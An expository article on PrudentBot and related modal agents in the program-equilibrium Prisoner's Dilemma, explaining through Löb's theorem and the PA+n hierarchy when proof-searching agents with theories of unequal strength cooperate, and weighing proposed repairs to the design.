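# PrudentBot's use of PA+1 and cooperation between agents with proof systems of unequal strength

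## Why does PrudentBot need a theory stronger than Peano arithmetic?

PrudentBot is a program that plays the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma against another program, in a version of the game where each player reads the other's source code before moving. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) introduced it. PrudentBot searches for mathematical proofs about its opponent and cooperates only if two exist: one that the opponent cooperates with it, and one that the opponent defects against a program that always defects. The first proof has to be in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the natural numbers. The second may use a slightly stronger set of axioms, without which PrudentBot would defect against its own copy.

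### The game between programs

In the Prisoner's Dilemma two players each choose, once, to cooperate (C) or defect (D), and neither sees the other's choice first. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, use these payoffs, with the row player's number first:

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
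| **Defect** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Defecting earns one point more than cooperating, whatever the opponent does. Two players who defect for this reason get 0 each, when they would have got 2 each if both had cooperated.

That argument assumes that the opponent's action stays the same when one's own changes, which need not be true between programs that read each other's code. In the 1980s J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee each described a program, which Barasz and colleagues call CliqueBot, that cooperates if the opponent's source code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two copies of CliqueBot cooperate, and CliqueBot is *unexploitable*, meaning that it never cooperates with an opponent that defects. However, an extra comment in one copy is enough to make both defect. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, note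 that Howard wrote his version in BASIC and McAfee wrote his as a formula of recursion theory, so the two original CliqueBots would have defected against each other.

A better program would respond to what its opponent does, regardless of how the opponent's code is written. It could run that code to find out, but two programs that simulate each other never finish. Proofs can avoid this problem, because it is often possible to prove what a program will do without running it.

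### What arithmetic can prove about proofs

Sentences of Peano arithmetic (PA) are only about numbers, but a number can encode any finite text, including a program, and PA can represent a program's execution as a calculation. "Program X cooperates with program Y" can therefore be written as a sentence of arithmetic. A proof is also a finite text, so for any sentence φ there is a sentence □φ stating that some number encodes a PA proof of φ. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) distinguishes two easily confused statements: "PA proves φ" is a claim people make about PA from outside, while □φ is a sentence that can appear as a line within a PA proof.

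When PA proves φ, it also proves □φ, because checking a particular proof is a finite calculation. The absence of a proof can't be verified this way, because no finite calculation can check all of the infinitely many candidate proofs.

The symbol ⊥ stands for a contradiction, such as 0 = 1, so ¬□⊥ states that PA is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA does not prove ¬□⊥ if PA is consistent. An inconsistent PA would prove every sentence, because everything follows from a contradiction, so if even one sentence lacks a PA proof, PA is consistent. A PA proof that some sentence φ has no PA proof would therefore yield a PA proof of PA's consistency. Hence, if PA is consistent, it cannot prove that any particular sentence lacks a PA proof.

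PA+1 is PA together with the axiom that PA is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, PA+1 does not prove its own consistency either, so PA+2 adds that as an axiom. In general, PA+0 is PA, and PA+(n+1) is PA+n together with the axiom that PA+n is consistent. Nearly all mathematicians accept that every theory in this sequence is *sound*, meaning that it proves only true statements, and the results below assume this.

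The other tool is Löb's theorem, from 1955. It concerns sentences of the form □φ → φ, "if PA proves φ, then φ". Anyone who accepts PA accepts all of these, yet PA proves very few of them. Löb showed that if PA proves □φ → φ, then PA already proves φ. Levine remarks that Gödel's theorem is the special case where φ is ⊥. The sentence □⊥ → ⊥ is another way of writing ¬□⊥, so if PA proved it, PA would prove a contradiction.

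The general theorem follows from Gödel's. Suppose PA proves □φ → φ but does not prove φ. Then adding ¬φ to PA gives a consistent theory. This larger theory proves ¬φ, so by the implication it also proves that PA does not prove φ. PA does not prove φ exactly when PA with ¬φ added is consistent. The larger theory would therefore prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out for it just as for PA.

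### FairBot and the Löbian circle

FairBot cooperates if and only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it. Writing X(Y) = C for "X cooperates with Y", its definition is

FairBot(X) = C ↔ □[X(FairBot) = C].

FairBot is unexploitable, since it cooperates only when it has a proof that the opponent does too, and PA proves nothing false. It is harder to see what happens when two FairBots meet. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), which treats a version with proofs of limited length, describes the natural guess that both should defect, because neither program is instructed to take a "leap of faith" and so each should fail to find a proof that the other cooperates.

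The guess is wrong. Take two FairBots whose code may differ in every detail. Let A be the sentence "the first cooperates with the second" and B the sentence "the second cooperates with the first".

1. By the definition of FairBot, PA proves □A → B and □B → A.
2. So PA proves (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B).
3. PA also proves □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B), because a proof of "A and B" yields a proof of each.
4. Joining these, PA proves □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B).
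5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A ∧ B.

Both searches succeed and both programs cooperate. Barasz and colleagues credit the result to Vladimir Slepnev and call the pair of implications in the first step a "Löbian circle".

No similar circular argument leads to mutual defection. FairBot cooperates if there is a proof in PA that its opponent cooperates, and otherwise defects. A proof in PA that FairBot defects would therefore have to show that no such proof of cooperation exists, and PA never proves that a statement is unprovable in PA.

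### The case against FairBot

CooperateBot always cooperates. PA can prove this from its code, so FairBot cooperates with it and earns 2, when defecting would have earned 3. Barasz and colleagues consider this a serious defect and argue the point with a deliberately silly example. You have a cold and must decide whether to go out, where you would infect your friends. The virus also has a choice, in a sense, because it could mutate and make you so ill that you go to hospital, where it would have a small chance of starting an outbreak. It almost certainly won't. The payoffs form a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus is a CooperateBot, but nobody feels obliged to go out and spread the virus because it doesn't mutate. Almost anything that takes no account of your decisions can be cast as a CooperateBot, so a program that cooperates with all of them will waste a great deal.

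Barasz and colleagues argue that the intuition that a player who cooperates with everyone is the last one you should cheat comes from picturing the program as a person. LaVictoire and colleagues concede in a footnote that one might call FairBot's cooperation with such a player "no great fault". The virus example does rely on hardly anyone caring how viruses fare, and Barasz and colleagues grant that for someone who did care, the payoffs would no longer form a Prisoner's Dilemma. But this is also the best defence of their position, because if the payoffs in the table already include everything a player cares about, 3 is better than 2 and the player has no further reason to be kind.

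FairBot can't be mended by adjusting its one test. To show this, Barasz and colleagues define a class of programs, the *modal agents*. A program X is a modal agent if there are a formula φ and a finite list of simpler modal agents Y₁, …, Yₙ such that, for every opponent Z, PA proves

X(Z) = C ↔ φ(Z(X) = C, Z(Y₁) = C, …, Z(Yₙ) = C),

where every mention of Z's actions in φ stands inside a box. What X does thus depends only on what is provable about its opponent's actions against X and against the simpler agents. CliqueBot, which compares texts, falls outside the class. FairBot falls inside it and has rank 0, because its formula mentions no third program.

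Suppose X is a modal agent of rank 0 and PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. Then PA proves that this proof exists, and so proves that FairBot cooperates with X. PA also proves that CooperateBot cooperates with X. The formula for X has only one input, the opponent's action against X, and PA proves that this input is the same in both cases. So X also cooperates with CooperateBot. To cooperate provably with FairBot and still defect against CooperateBot, a modal agent must consider how its opponent acts toward another agent.

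### PrudentBot's two conditions

PrudentBot uses DefectBot, the program that always defects, as the third party:

```
PrudentBot(X):
    if PA proves "X cooperates with PrudentBot"
       and PA+1 proves "X defects against DefectBot":
        cooperate
    else:
        defect
```

It will help to call the theory in the first condition the *search theory* and the theory in the second the *check theory*. As a modal formula, with PB for PrudentBot and DB for DefectBot, the definition reads

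PB(X) = C ↔ □[X(PB) = C] ∧ □[¬□⊥ → X(DB) = D].

The second box contains a conditional because PA+1 is PA with one extra axiom, ¬□⊥. Proving φ with that axiom is equivalent to proving, without it, that the axiom implies φ. So PA+1 proves φ exactly when PA proves ¬□⊥ → φ.

The first condition alone keeps PrudentBot from cooperating with a defector. If PrudentBot cooperates, PA has proved that the opponent cooperates, and since PA is sound, the opponent does. The second condition, without which PrudentBot would be FairBot, only screens out opponents like CooperateBot, which would cooperate even with a program that never cooperates. An error in this check could make PrudentBot miss a chance to exploit an opponent or to cooperate with one, but it could not make PrudentBot cooperate with a defector.

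### Where a PA-only version fails

PrudentBot's check has to establish that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot does defect, because it searches for a PA proof that DefectBot cooperates and there isn't one. The difficulty is proving that no such proof exists.

PA proves that DefectBot defects, simply by following its code. For PA, then, "DefectBot cooperates" is equivalent to ⊥. FairBot cooperates with DefectBot exactly if PA proves that sentence, so PA can establish

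FairBot(DB) = C ↔ □⊥.

Arbital's *Modal combat*, an encyclopedia-style article on these programs, gives the same calculation. The right-hand side of the equivalence means that PA is inconsistent. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, including the false statement that DefectBot cooperates. FairBot's search would find that proof, and FairBot would cooperate. Proving that FairBot defects against DefectBot therefore requires proving ¬□⊥, which PA cannot do but PA+1 has as an axiom.

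The need for a stronger theory is easy to miss. In a comment under *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, an essay on a variant of FairBot, the essay's author reports being surprised that the match against DefectBot needed a consistency assumption, though it seemed obvious in retrospect. The author adds that this difficulty gave them some intuition for PrudentBot's use of PA+1.

Now suppose PrudentBot used PA for both conditions. Against FairBot, the second condition would require PA to prove FairBot(DB) = D. PA can't, so this PA-only PrudentBot defects. FairBot finds no proof that the PA-only version cooperates, so it defects too, and each gets 0. Two copies of the PA-only version also defect against each other. Each copy cooperates with DefectBot only if PA proves both that DefectBot cooperates with the copy and that DefectBot defects against DefectBot. The first statement is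 again equivalent to ⊥ and the second is provable at once, so the copy cooperates with DefectBot exactly if □⊥. Ruling that out again requires PA's consistency.

The PA-only version would still cooperate with some programs. For example, it would cooperate with a program that defects if its opponent's text matches DefectBot's and cooperates otherwise, because PA can verify both of PrudentBot's conditions by direct calculation. The programs it rejects are those that defect because a proof search fails. These include FairBot and every version of PrudentBot, which are the programs PrudentBot was designed to cooperate with.

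PrudentBot could be redefined without a theory stronger than PA, but it would then lose cooperation with FairBot and with copies of itself. The altered version would cooperate if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with it and does not prove that the opponent cooperates with DefectBot. A commenter under the Payorian essay half-remembers PrudentBot as something like this. FairBot meets the second condition, because PA does not prove that FairBot cooperates with DefectBot. But FairBot needs a PA proof that the altered PrudentBot cooperates, and such a proof would have to establish that some sentence has no PA proof, which PA never proves. FairBot would therefore defect, and so would a copy of the altered PrudentBot. The original definition avoids this problem because both of its conditions require a proof to exist, and when a proof does exist, PA can confirm it.

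Another commenter in the same discussion calls the original definition "hacky" because it singles out DefectBot and assumes exactly one level of extra strength. The second complaint is partly justified. One level is enough here because FairBot and PrudentBot search in PA for proofs that their opponents cooperate, and the failure of a PA search follows from PA's consistency alone. If an opponent searched in a stronger theory, the check would need more strength too.

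### How the circle closes

Barasz and colleagues prove that PrudentBot is unexploitable, cooperates with FairBot and with itself, and defects against CooperateBot. The soundness of PA has already settled the first claim. For FairBot, let A be "PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot" and B "FairBot cooperates with PrudentBot". FairBot's definition gives B ↔ □A. PrudentBot's gives

A ↔ □B ∧ □[¬□⊥ → FairBot(DB) = D].

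If PrudentBot didn't also require a proof in PA+1 that FairBot defects against DefectBot, the two bots would be in the same position as two FairBots. Each would cooperate if PA proved that the other cooperates, and mutual cooperation would follow by Löb's theorem. Because the argument runs inside PA, the extra requirement can be dropped only if PA proves that it is met, even if it is in fact met. Such a proof seems impossible, since FairBot's defection against DefectBot is equivalent to PA's consistency, which PA cannot prove if it is consistent.

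The way out is that PA never has to prove that FairBot defects. It has to prove that PA+1 proves it, and that is a much weaker demand. From the equivalence above, PA proves the conditional

¬□⊥ → FairBot(DB) = D,

"if PA is consistent, then FairBot defects against DefectBot". Proving a conditional commits nobody to its first half. Someone who doubts a premise can still check that an argument from it is valid. And because PA proves this conditional, with a definite finite proof, PA also proves that the proof exists:

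□[¬□⊥ → FairBot(DB) = D].

When the opponent is FairBot, the last part of PrudentBot's formula is the statement "PA+1 proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot". PA cannot infer from this statement that FairBot defects against DefectBot, but PrudentBot's definition doesn't require that inference.

With the last part proved, PrudentBot's formula simplifies in PA to A ↔ □B. Together with B ↔ □A, this forms the Löbian circle again, so PA proves A ∧ B, and PrudentBot and FairBot cooperate.

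With two PrudentBots, the only difference is that PA+1 must now prove that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot. PA proves that DefectBot defects against PrudentBot. If PA is consistent, it therefore has no proof that DefectBot cooperates, so PrudentBot's first condition fails and PrudentBot defects. This reasoning is a proof in PA+1, and PA can confirm that the proof exists. Each PrudentBot's formula then reduces to "cooperate if PA proves that the other does", and the two cooperate by the same argument as before. The PA-only version defects because its second condition is false, regardless of what PA can confirm.

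The 2014 paper also checked its results with a computer program that works out what happens when modal agents play each other. Duclaux and colleagues report that A. M. Berns has since formalised these agents in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof.

PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot and gets a payoff of 3. CooperateBot meets PrudentBot's first condition but fails the second. It cooperates with DefectBot, and PA+1 is sound, so PA+1 does not prove that CooperateBot defects against DefectBot. PrudentBot defects because its search for a proof in PA+1 fails. Proving that PrudentBot defects requires the consistency of PA+1, which is the axiom that PA+2 adds.

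## When do agents with different theories cooperate?

Programmers who write their agents independently may well pick different axioms. One agent might search for proofs in PA and the other in PA+1, and neither choice is a mistake, since both theories are sound. Two FairBots still cooperate in this case, but two PrudentBots sometimes don't, because each has to prove that its opponent defects against DefectBot, which gets harder as the theory the opponent searches in gets stronger.

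### FairBots need only a common core

Suppose FairBot-T searches for proofs in a theory T and FairBot-U searches in a theory U. LaVictoire and colleagues show that the two cooperate if there is a theory S in which the Löbian argument works, T and U each prove everything that S proves, and S can prove that they do.

PA can serve as S whenever T and U both include its axioms, regardless of what else they prove. Let A be "FairBot-T cooperates with FairBot-U" and B be "FairBot-U cooperates with FairBot-T". A PA proof of B is also a proof in T, so if one exists, FairBot-T cooperates. PA can verify this reasoning, so it proves □B → A, and in the same way it proves □A → B. These two implications form the Löbian circle, so PA proves A ∧ B. T and U then prove it as well, so each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates.

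Two agents can cooperate even when their theories contradict each other. LaVictoire and colleagues give the example of a FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+1 and another that searches in PA+¬Con(PA), which is PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the latter theory is consistent if PA is, but it isn't sound, because the added axiom is false.

The false axiom does let some other opponents exploit a FairBot. For example, a program that cooperates only if PA proves a contradiction will in reality always defect, but PA+¬Con(PA) proves that it cooperates, so a FairBot that relies on PA+¬Con(PA) cooperates with it and gets −1. FairBots that share a core can cooperate with each other, but a FairBot is guaranteed to be unexploitable only if its own theory is sound.

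*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) addresses the broader question of whether players still cooperate if they use different methods of reaching robust cooperation, and concludes that they do. Yet PrudentBots with different theories can fail to cooperate even though they share a method.

### A corrected answer about PrudentBots

In 2013, a reader commenting on LessWrong's announcement of the preprint by Barasz and colleagues asked whether two PrudentBots cooperate if they use theories of different strength. One of the paper's authors answered yes, and said the team had checked this both formally and by computer. The author then corrected the answer, saying that two PrudentBots cooperate if and only if each one's check theory can prove that the other's search theory is consistent. The reader pointed out that a PrudentBot that uses PA and PA+1 therefore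 won't cooperate with one that uses PA+1 and PA+2.

The correction did not include a proof, but the rule follows from the definitions. PrudentBot(m,n) denotes the version with search theory PA+m and check theory PA+n, so the original is PrudentBot(0,1).

The first thing to work out is what PrudentBot(m,n) does against DefectBot. It cooperates if PA+m proves that DefectBot cooperates with it and PA+n proves that DefectBot defects against DefectBot. The second proof always exists, since it only requires following DefectBot's code. The first exists only if PA+m proves a contradiction. Therefore

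PrudentBot(m,n)(DB) = C ↔ □^(m+1) ⊥.

PrudentBot(m,n) defects against DefectBot if and only if PA+m is consistent. This condition doesn't depend on n, so an agent's check theory doesn't affect how hard it is for others to check that agent.

When PrudentBot(m,n) plays PrudentBot(m′,n′), its check succeeds only if PA+n proves that PA+m′ is consistent. PA+(m′+1) has this as an axiom, and every later theory in the sequence proves it. PA+m′ can't prove its own consistency, so no weaker theory can prove that PA+m′ is consistent either. The check of PrudentBot(m,n) therefore succeeds exactly when n ≥ m′+1. By the same reasoning, its opponent's check succeeds exactly when n′ ≥ m+1.

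If both checks succeed, PA can confirm that they do, because in each case there is a definite proof to point to. What remains of each agent is a FairBot, one searching in PA+m and the other in PA+m′, and these cooperate by the argument above. If either check fails, the agent that made it defects. Its opponent then has no proof of cooperation to find, since its search theory is sound, and it defects too. Hence PrudentBot(m,n) and PrudentBot(m′,n′) cooperate if and only if

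n ≥ m′+1 and n′ ≥ m+1.

A FairBot that searches in PA+m′ also defects against DefectBot if and only if PA+m′ is consistent. FairBot doesn't check how its opponent plays against DefectBot, so the only condition for PrudentBot(m,n) to cooperate with it is n ≥ m′+1.

| First agent | Second agent | First agent's check | Second agent's check | Both play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrudentBot(0,1) | PrudentBot(0,1) | 1 ≥ 1, succeeds | 1 ≥ 1, succeeds | C |
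| PrudentBot(0,1) | PrudentBot(1,2) | 1 ≥ 2, fails | 2 ≥ 1, succeeds | D |
| PrudentBot(0,100) | PrudentBot(0,1) | 100 ≥ 1, succeeds | 1 ≥ 1, succeeds | C |
| PrudentBot(0,100) | PrudentBot(99,1000) | 100 ≥ 100, succeeds | 1000 ≥ 1, succeeds | C |
| PrudentBot(0,99) | PrudentBot(99,1000) | 99 ≥ 100, fails | 1000 ≥ 1, succeeds | D |
| PrudentBot(0,1) | FairBot in PA+1 | 1 ≥ 2, fails | none | D |

The two matches with PrudentBot(0,100) are examples from the LessWrong thread, and another comment there gives the result against the FairBot in PA+1. The match with PrudentBot(0,99) follows from the rule and shows how sharp the boundary is. PrudentBot(0,99) runs its check in PA+99, the same theory PrudentBot(99,1000) searches in, and PA+99 can't prove its own consistency.

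### Evaluating a match by heights

A program can confirm such results without searching for proofs. Barasz and colleagues used one to check their results, and it also helped them find PrudentBot. Before they had the program, their best candidate was an agent called Masquerade, which didn't cooperate with the original FairBot.

Arbital describes the general procedure. Substitute the agents' formulas into each other, solve the resulting self-referential equation to get a sentence that mentions no agents, and ask whether this sentence is true. For small cases it is easier to work with a list of *heights*, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. Every sentence about a match is either true or false at each height, according to these rules:

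- ⊥ is false at every height.
- "And", "or", "not" and "if" work as usual within a height.
- □φ is true at a height if φ is true at every lower height.

Every boxed sentence is true at height 0, even □⊥, because no height is lower than 0. At height 1, □⊥ is false because ⊥ is false at height 0, but □□⊥ is true because □⊥ is true at height 0. In general, □^j ⊥ is true exactly at the heights below j.

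Height 0 describes an imaginary situation in which PA is inconsistent. At height 1, PA is consistent but PA+1 isn't, and at each further height one more theory is consistent. In reality all of these theories are consistent, so the actual outcome of a match is the value that persists as the height increases.

PA+n adds the axiom ¬□^n ⊥, which is true at height n and above. "PA+n proves φ" is therefore true at a given height if φ is true at every lower height that is at least n. This means that a proof search in a stronger theory leaves out more of the lowest heights.

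Logicians call such structures Kripke frames. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* suggests an intuitive reading in which the frame represents levels of imagining: the real situation, then you imagining your opponent, then you imagining your opponent imagining you.

PrudentBot(0,1) cooperates with its own copy, as the rule predicts. The statement "PrudentBot(0,1) defects against DefectBot" is equivalent to ¬□⊥, which is false at height 0 and true at every height above it. Each copy checks this statement in PA+1, which excludes height 0, so the check succeeds at every height. Each copy therefore cooperates at a given height if the other cooperates at every lower height. There are no heights below 0, so both cooperate at height 0 and, by induction, at every height above it.

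Against PrudentBot(1,2) the calculation goes differently:

| Height | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does PrudentBot(1,2) defect against DefectBot? | no | no | yes | yes |
| Does the check by PrudentBot(0,1) succeed? | yes | yes | no | no |
| PrudentBot(0,1) against PrudentBot(1,2) | C | C | D | D |
| PrudentBot(1,2) against PrudentBot(0,1) | C | C | C | D |

"PrudentBot(1,2) defects against DefectBot" is equivalent to ¬□□⊥, which is false at heights 0 and 1 and true from height 2 upward. The check by PrudentBot(0,1) ignores height 0 but not height 1, so from height 2 upward the check fails and PrudentBot(0,1) defects. The check by PrudentBot(1,2) succeeds at every height, and PrudentBot(1,2) cooperates until height 3, the first height with a defection by PrudentBot(0,1) below it. Only the last column describes the actual game. The column for height 2, where PrudentBot(1,2)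 cooperates and PrudentBot(0,1) defects, describes a hypothetical situation in which PA+2 is inconsistent.

The height at which the values settle also shows how strong a theory is needed to prove the result. Here, PA+3 proves that both agents defect. LaVictoire and colleagues note that for any two of the agents they define, some PA+n proves what the two do against each other.

### The asymmetry objection

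In the match between PrudentBot(0,1) and PrudentBot(1,2), the stronger agent can prove everything it needs to know about the weaker one, but the weaker agent can't do the same. Both get 0 when they could have had 2, although neither would have exploited the other, because each cooperates only when a sound theory proves that its opponent does.

This objection to PrudentBot comes from forum discussion and from the definitions; no named paper presents it. In the LessWrong thread, one commenter complained that refusing to cooperate with agents whose actions one can't decide means, in practice, "defect against anyone who is sufficiently smarter than you". The reply was that this depends on how the smarter agent uses its intelligence. If an agent has very powerful methods available but acts immediately on a simple proof, a weaker opponent can work out what it will do. On this view, the policy excludes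 only agents that won't let you figure out how they will respond "to you in particular".

That answer works for many agents, but not for PrudentBot(1,2), which does act on simple proofs because every PA proof is also a PA+1 proof. It even cooperates with the ordinary FairBot, which searches only in PA and can prove that PrudentBot(1,2) will cooperate with it. PrudentBot(0,1) instead fails to prove how PrudentBot(1,2) would treat DefectBot, which isn't in the game.

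FairBot therefore gets 2 against an opponent from which PrudentBot gets 0. Arbital states that PrudentBot "dominates" FairBot, which is wrong if it means that PrudentBot does at least as well against every modal agent. PrudentBot(1,2) is one counterexample, and a FairBot that searches in PA+1 is another. This second agent isn't complicated, since it is FairBot with one extra axiom that nearly every mathematician accepts. It therefore contradicts a comment in the LessWrong thread that PrudentBot's mistakes are all against complicated agents that nobody would realistically submit.

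PrudentBot can defect against an unexploitable agent even if that agent uses only PA. The discussion under *Is there only one FairBot?* considers a bot that cooperates if PA proves that PA proves that its opponent cooperates. This bot is unexploitable and cooperates with itself. Against DefectBot it cooperates exactly if □□⊥, so proving that it defects requires the consistency of PA+1. PrudentBot defects against it because PA+1 can't prove its own consistency. As one participant observes, the bot is unexploitable but not *provably* so.

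The check also does not favour opponents with better axioms. The FairBot that searches in PA+¬Con(PA) defects against DefectBot if and only if that theory is consistent, and PA proves that if PA is consistent, so is PA+¬Con(PA). PA+1 can therefore prove that this FairBot defects against DefectBot. The definitions then imply that the original PrudentBot cooperates with this FairBot, whose extra axiom is false, although it defects against one whose extra axiom is true. The outcome depends on how much consistency one has to assume to show that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

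Under the rule for (m,n) and (m′,n′), an agent playing other PrudentBots can only lose partners by strengthening its search theory (raising m), because its opponents then need more axioms to prove that its search for a proof of DefectBot's cooperation will fail. It can only gain partners by strengthening its check theory (raising n), which lets it prove this about more opponents. Raising m doesn't even help it find proofs that another PrudentBot cooperates, because whenever two PrudentBots cooperate, PA already proves it.

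The effect is most severe if every programmer copies the original design one or more levels up, with a check theory exactly one step stronger than the search theory. PrudentBot(k,k+1) and PrudentBot(j,j+1) cooperate only if k+1 ≥ j+1 and j+1 ≥ k+1, so k must equal j. Each version cooperates with versions at its own level, even if their code differs, and defects against all the others. The axioms therefore divide these PrudentBots into cliques, much as program text did for CliqueBot.

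## Can the design be repaired?

The cliques form when every programmer sets the check theory one step above the search theory. PrudentBot's definition doesn't require the gap to be one step, so the simplest repair is to raise only the check theory. Other proposals drop the test against DefectBot or base cooperation on a different criterion.

### A stronger check

Barasz and colleagues remark that a PrudentBot with a much higher PA+n in its second condition cooperates with more agents and is just as safe. In the online discussion of their preprint, one of them expected to submit a version that searches in PA and checks in PA+N for some large N, and saw no simple downside. For example, PrudentBot(0,100) cooperates with every PrudentBot(m,n) with m at most 99 and n at least 1. If all programmers followed this approach, their PrudentBots would all cooperate with one another, because each would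 search in PA and every check theory from PA+1 upward proves that PA is consistent.

A stronger check also lets PrudentBot cooperate with the bot from *Is there only one FairBot?* that cooperates if PA proves that PA proves that its opponent cooperates. PrudentBot(0,1) rejects this bot because PA+1 can't prove that the bot defects against DefectBot, but PA+2 can. If a bot uses k nested claims of provability instead of two, the check must use PA+k.

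The change is safe because the first condition, which still uses PA, protects PrudentBot from defectors. The programmer who raises n assumes only that PA+n is sound. If PA+n were inconsistent, it would prove that every opponent defects against DefectBot, so the second condition would always hold. PrudentBot would then behave like FairBot, losing only the chance to exploit CooperateBots.

Another participant in the discussion suggested going beyond the sequence to ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. ZFC proves that every PA+n is consistent, because it can construct the natural numbers as a set and show that the axioms are true of them. A PrudentBot that checks in ZFC therefore accepts every FairBot and PrudentBot whose search theory is some PA+m. The author agreed that this would be even better in practice but noted that the modal formalism can't express it.

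However, a stronger check theory would let more FairBots pass but not all of them, because Gödel's theorem applies to the check theory too. A FairBot that searches in ZFC defects against DefectBot if and only if ZFC is consistent, and ZFC can't prove its own consistency. In general, a FairBot will fail PrudentBot's check if it searches in the same theory that the check uses, as long as that theory is sound.

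Raising n also makes it harder to prove that PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot. The proof takes PA+2 for the original PrudentBot and PA+(n+1) for PrudentBot(0,n), because the search that has to fail is now in PA+n. An opponent whose decision depended on how PrudentBot treats CooperateBots would need a theory that strong. Other PrudentBots don't check this, so a high n doesn't stop them and PrudentBot from cooperating.

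### Can everyone keep a weak search theory?

A high check theory solves the problem completely if everyone searches in PA. Against FairBots and other PrudentBots there is no reason to search in anything stronger. Barasz and colleagues define a family of agents, WaitFairBot_K, against which there is:

WaitFairBot_K(X) = C ↔ ¬□^(K+1) ⊥ ∧ □[¬□^K ⊥ → X(WaitFairBot_K) = C].

The second part of the formula is the condition of a FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+K. The first part adds that PA+K must be consistent. This addition matters even though PA+K is consistent, because an opponent must prove that consistency to prove that WaitFairBot_K cooperates.

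Barasz and colleagues don't work out how PrudentBot(m,n) fares against WaitFairBot_K, but the answer follows from their definitions. PrudentBot's check that WaitFairBot_K defects against DefectBot succeeds for every n. WaitFairBot_K cooperates with DefectBot only if PA+K is consistent and proves the false statement that DefectBot cooperates. Proving that statement would make PA+K inconsistent, so PA alone proves that WaitFairBot_K defects against DefectBot.

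A PA+m proof that WaitFairBot_K cooperates would yield a PA+m proof that PA+K is consistent. If m is at most K, no such proof exists, because PA+K includes everything in PA+m and can't prove its own consistency. PrudentBot therefore can't find a proof that WaitFairBot_K cooperates, and both agents defect.

If m is at least K+1, PrudentBot and WaitFairBot_K cooperate with each other. Suppose PA proves that PrudentBot cooperates. Then PA+K proves it too, so WaitFairBot_K's search succeeds. PA+m proves that the search succeeds and that PA+K is consistent, so it proves that WaitFairBot_K cooperates. PrudentBot therefore cooperates. PA can carry out this argument, so it proves that if PA proves that PrudentBot cooperates, then PrudentBot cooperates. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that PrudentBot cooperates. WaitFairBot_K finds the proof and cooperates as well.

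So PrudentBot(m,n) cooperates with WaitFairBot_K if and only if m ≥ K+1. But a PrudentBot that raises m to win this partner loses every PrudentBot whose check theory is below PA+(m+1):

| | WaitFairBot_0 | WaitFairBot_9 | PrudentBot(0,1) | PrudentBot(0,100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrudentBot(0,1000) | D | D | C | C |
| PrudentBot(1,1000) | C | D | D | C |
| PrudentBot(10,1000) | C | C | D | C |
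| PrudentBot(100,1000) | C | C | D | D |

No value of m secures cooperation with every WaitFairBot. Barasz and colleagues sketch a proof that any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to cooperate with WaitFairBot_K when K is large enough. WaitFairBot_K defects against everyone at heights 0 to K, just as DefectBot does, so an agent that has settled on defecting against DefectBot by height K also settles on defecting against WaitFairBot_K.

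I wouldn't expect anyone to submit a WaitFairBot, whose extra clause only makes its cooperation harder to prove.

 The practical advice to search in PA and check in something much stronger survives this objection, unless such opponents turn out to be common.

### Dropping the test against DefectBot

The asymmetry comes entirely from the second condition, so another approach is to replace it. *Yet More Modal Combat*, a forum post, gives a separate reason for doing so. PrudentBot checks what its opponent would do against DefectBot, but a real opponent that found itself playing DefectBot might decide that investigating this odd situation mattered more than the game. The post's goal is therefore to find an agent that considers only the match it is in.

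The theorem about rank 0 agents is an obstacle to repair. It shows that a modal agent that consults no third party can't both provably cooperate with FairBot and exploit CooperateBot. This also holds for FairBots with stronger theories. When such a FairBot cooperates with a rank 0 agent, it has found a proof that PA can check. PA therefore proves that this FairBot cooperates, just as it proves that CooperateBot does, so the agent must treat the two alike.

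The agent in *Yet More Modal Combat* uses a weak theory W and a strong theory S:

```
TwoTheoryBot(X):
    if W proves "X cooperates with TwoTheoryBot":
        defect
    else if S proves "X cooperates with TwoTheoryBot":
        cooperate
    else:
        defect
```

W can prove that CooperateBot cooperates, so TwoTheoryBot exploits it. If S is sound, TwoTheoryBot never cooperates with a defector. According to the post, TwoTheoryBot should cooperate with copies of itself, with similar designs and with some FairBots.

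Commenters found that TwoTheoryBot can fail to cooperate with FairBots. One pointed out that if W is PA and the FairBot also searches in PA, both defect, because the FairBot can't prove that TwoTheoryBot's first search fails. Another made the general point that a FairBot that searches in T can cooperate with TwoTheoryBot only if T proves that W is consistent. The asymmetry therefore returns, since a partner again needs a theory strong enough to prove that another agent's theory is consistent.

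No sound FairBot is strong enough. If a FairBot cooperated, W could check the proof that the FairBot had found and so prove that the FairBot cooperates. TwoTheoryBot would then defect, and the FairBot's theory would have proved a falsehood. This holds even if W is Robinson arithmetic, a fragment of PA without induction that the post suggests as a weak theory, because Robinson arithmetic can also check any particular proof. To avoid this, the post mentions limiting the length of W's proofs instead of its axioms.

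TwoTheoryBot cooperates with its own copy if S proves that W is consistent. W can't prove that the copy cooperates, because it would have to prove that a search in W fails. S can prove that both bots' searches in W fail, which reduces the match to one between two FairBots.

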